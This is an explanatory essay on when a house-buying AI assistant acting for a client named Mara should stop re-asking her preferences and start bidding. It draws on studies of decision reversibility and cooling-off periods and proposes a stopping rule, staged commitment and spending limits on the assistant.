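Students in the first experiment may have chosen more carefully when they knew the choice was final, so in a second experiment, students picked one of two art posters before learning whether they could exchange it. As in the first experiment, those who could not exchange their choice came to like it more. Yet 66% of 89 other students said they would rather join the version of the experiment that allowed exchanges. Gilbert and Ebert propose that people look for the good in what they can't change but keep looking for faults in what they can.

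The main comparisons involved only 25 and 29 students, and the p-values were .03 and .05, so the results could easily have been flukes. Neither experiment appears to have had a preregistered replication. Related studies mostly agree with them, but the 2016 review *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* goes too far in calling the evidence unequivocal. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset* describes a similar poster study in which final choices pleased people who tend to settle for "good enough", while people who look for the best option were happier when they could still exchange their poster.

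Being satisfied with a choice is also different from having made a good one. Only one student asked to swap photographs, so nearly everyone in both groups kept the print they had first picked, but the groups differed in how they felt about it. If Mara buys a house with dangerous wiring, growing fond of it won't make it safer. Gilbert and Ebert themselves say that being able to change a decision is useful when people know little beforehand and could make a terrible mistake, which is often true of buying a house.

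The experiments concern what happens after a choice, so they don't justify skipping a check before bidding. They do suggest that the assistant should stop sending Mara listings once she has bought a house.

People also make little use of the right to change their minds. American law gives consumers a three-day cooling-off period to cancel certain contracts. In *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, Sovern (2014) surveyed businesses covered by these rules, and they reported that few customers cancelled. More than four-fifths of the businesses that answered a question about cost said the right had cost them little or nothing.

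A low cancellation rate is weak evidence that people's first decisions were good, for much the same reason that a high confirmation rate is weak evidence that a record is correct. Customers who heard about their right to cancel as well as reading about it were more likely to use it than those who received only a written notice, so some of those who received only the notice had probably overlooked it. Most customers may still have been happy with what they bought.

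### A stopping rule

To decide whether to run another round of questions, the assistant can compare what the round is worth with what the delay costs:

value of another round = chance of a change × (share of changes that improve − share that do harm) × stake

A change counts only if it would affect which house the assistant bids on. The stake is how much Mara gains from a change for the better, and the formula assumes that she loses the same amount from a change for the worse. The assistant should run the round if its value is greater than the loss from delay.

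Suppose there is a 12% chance that Mara will change a limit that matters in another round of revision, and that having the wrong limit would cost her $20,000. Waiting three days carries a 5% risk of losing a house worth $20,000 more to her than the next one she would find, so the expected cost of waiting is $1,000. If every change is an improvement, the round is worth 0.12 × $20,000, or $2,400, and the assistant should wait. If 30% of changes do $20,000 of harm instead, the round is worth 0.12 × (0.7 − 0.3) × $20,000, or $960, and the assistant should start bidding.

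The margin in the second case is only $40, far less than the likely error in these guesses. The break-even point is more useful. With these figures, another round stops being worthwhile once about 29% of changes do harm.

Harmful changes are easy to overlook because the latest answer feels like the most considered one. Suppose Mara gives her usual answer to a question 88% of the time, and the assistant always replaces her previous answer with her latest. Half of her changes will move away from her usual answer and half will move back to it, so asking again won't improve the result on average, however large the stake. The assistant would do better to follow the majority of three answers, which would match her usual one 96% of the time.

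A round is usually worth more if it gives her something new to consider. The table assumes the same 12% chance of a change and the same $20,000 stake.

| Next round | Share of changes that do harm | Value | What the assistant does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mara walks through an old house with a builder | 0% | $2,400 | Waits |
| She answers the same questions again after a long day | 30% | $960 | Bids |
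| Her answers vary at random and the newest one replaces the last | 50% | $0 | Bids |

The rule values only one round at a time. Booking a builder may change nothing by itself but make the next round very useful, in which case the assistant should value the two together. The rule also uses averages, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $200,000 the same as a 10% chance of losing $20,000. Mara might cope with the smaller loss but be ruined by the larger one, so she also needs firm limits on what the assistant can do.

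### Four ways to commit

*Paternalism and Deliberation* (Grossmann, 2025) tested whether people who make rules for others think a waiting period makes such limits less necessary. A player chose how many of 25 boxes to open and earned $20 for each, but one box wiped out all the earnings. A sample of 2,702 Americans set a cap on how many boxes a player could open.

Rule-makers set an average cap of 17 to 18 boxes whether the player decided at once, had to wait a day, or could revise the decision the next day. One group of rule-makers could also choose whether to impose the wait. The 38.7% who imposed it set caps just as strict as the rest of the group did. Yet rule-makers generally expected a day's wait to make the average player open about one box fewer, which would bring the player closer to the number the rule-makers considered right.

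Grossmann suggests that rule-makers see the two restrictions as suited to different people, with waits correcting moderate mistakes and caps preventing extreme ones. The experiment measured what rule-makers believed, so it doesn't show that waiting improves decisions. Still, the distinction makes sense for Mara, since a few days' delay might correct a slightly high maximum but would not stop a faulty assistant from offering $600,000.

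The assistant could combine several arrangements:

| Arrangement | How it could work for Mara | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed deadline | Revisions end at noon on Sunday, and the assistant must call her about anything unresolved | She can't keep revising forever | The deadline may come just before she learns something important |
| Staged commitment | For three days, the assistant only reports the offers it would have made. It then bids on houses much like those she has approved, and later on any house that meets her rules | Mistakes can surface before they cost money | A good house may sell during the first stage |
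| Limits on acting alone | It bids up to $450,000 by itself and calls her before offering between $450,000 and $475,000 | It reduces the damage a wrong answer can do | She has to be reachable |
| Right to withdraw | Its offers on older houses include the inspection condition | She can act on what the inspector finds | Sellers prefer offers without it, and it covers only serious faults |

Staged commitment and limits on acting alone suit an irreversible act best because both take effect before it. A right to withdraw is valuable if Mara can get one, but it lets her reverse the purchase only for a limited time and for certain reasons. A deadline ends the revisions but doesn't improve the specification.

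Suppose on the second day of the first stage, the assistant reports that it would have offered $470,000 for a house beside a primary school. Mara realises that she would hear the playground on Fridays, when she works from home. She adds a rule about daytime noise, and the mistake has cost her nothing. The stages can't remove all the risk, because she can't buy part of a house as a trial. They can only restrict the first real offers to the houses she is surest about.

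### When the answers never settle

If Mara keeps changing her mind, the assistant should first find out how much the answer matters. With the bad roof, for example, she seemed nearly indifferent, so little was at stake. In a case like that, she can pick one answer and stop revising.

The situation is different if she wants to buy one week and the next week thinks she should keep renting in case her father needs to move in with her. The stakes are then high, and if the assistant asks again, it may just learn her latest mood. It should make no binding offers by itself, but it can still prepare her to decide quickly, much as Murali and colleagues recommend for patients. She and the assistant can agree in advance on how to reach her, how long she will have, and which facts she wants to see first, such as the monthly cost and whether there is a bedroom on the ground floor.

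Holding back has drawbacks too. *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral* asked people how satisfied they were with the way they had handled imaginary decisions. Those who put a decision off gave an average rating of 55, compared with 70 for those who decided and 73 for those who turned the option down. People may defer because they are already torn, so the delay itself may not have caused their lower satisfaction. Still, Mara might prefer a definite "not this year" to months of calls about houses. She could renew her lease for six months, have the assistant stop searching, and return to the question when she knows more about her father's health.
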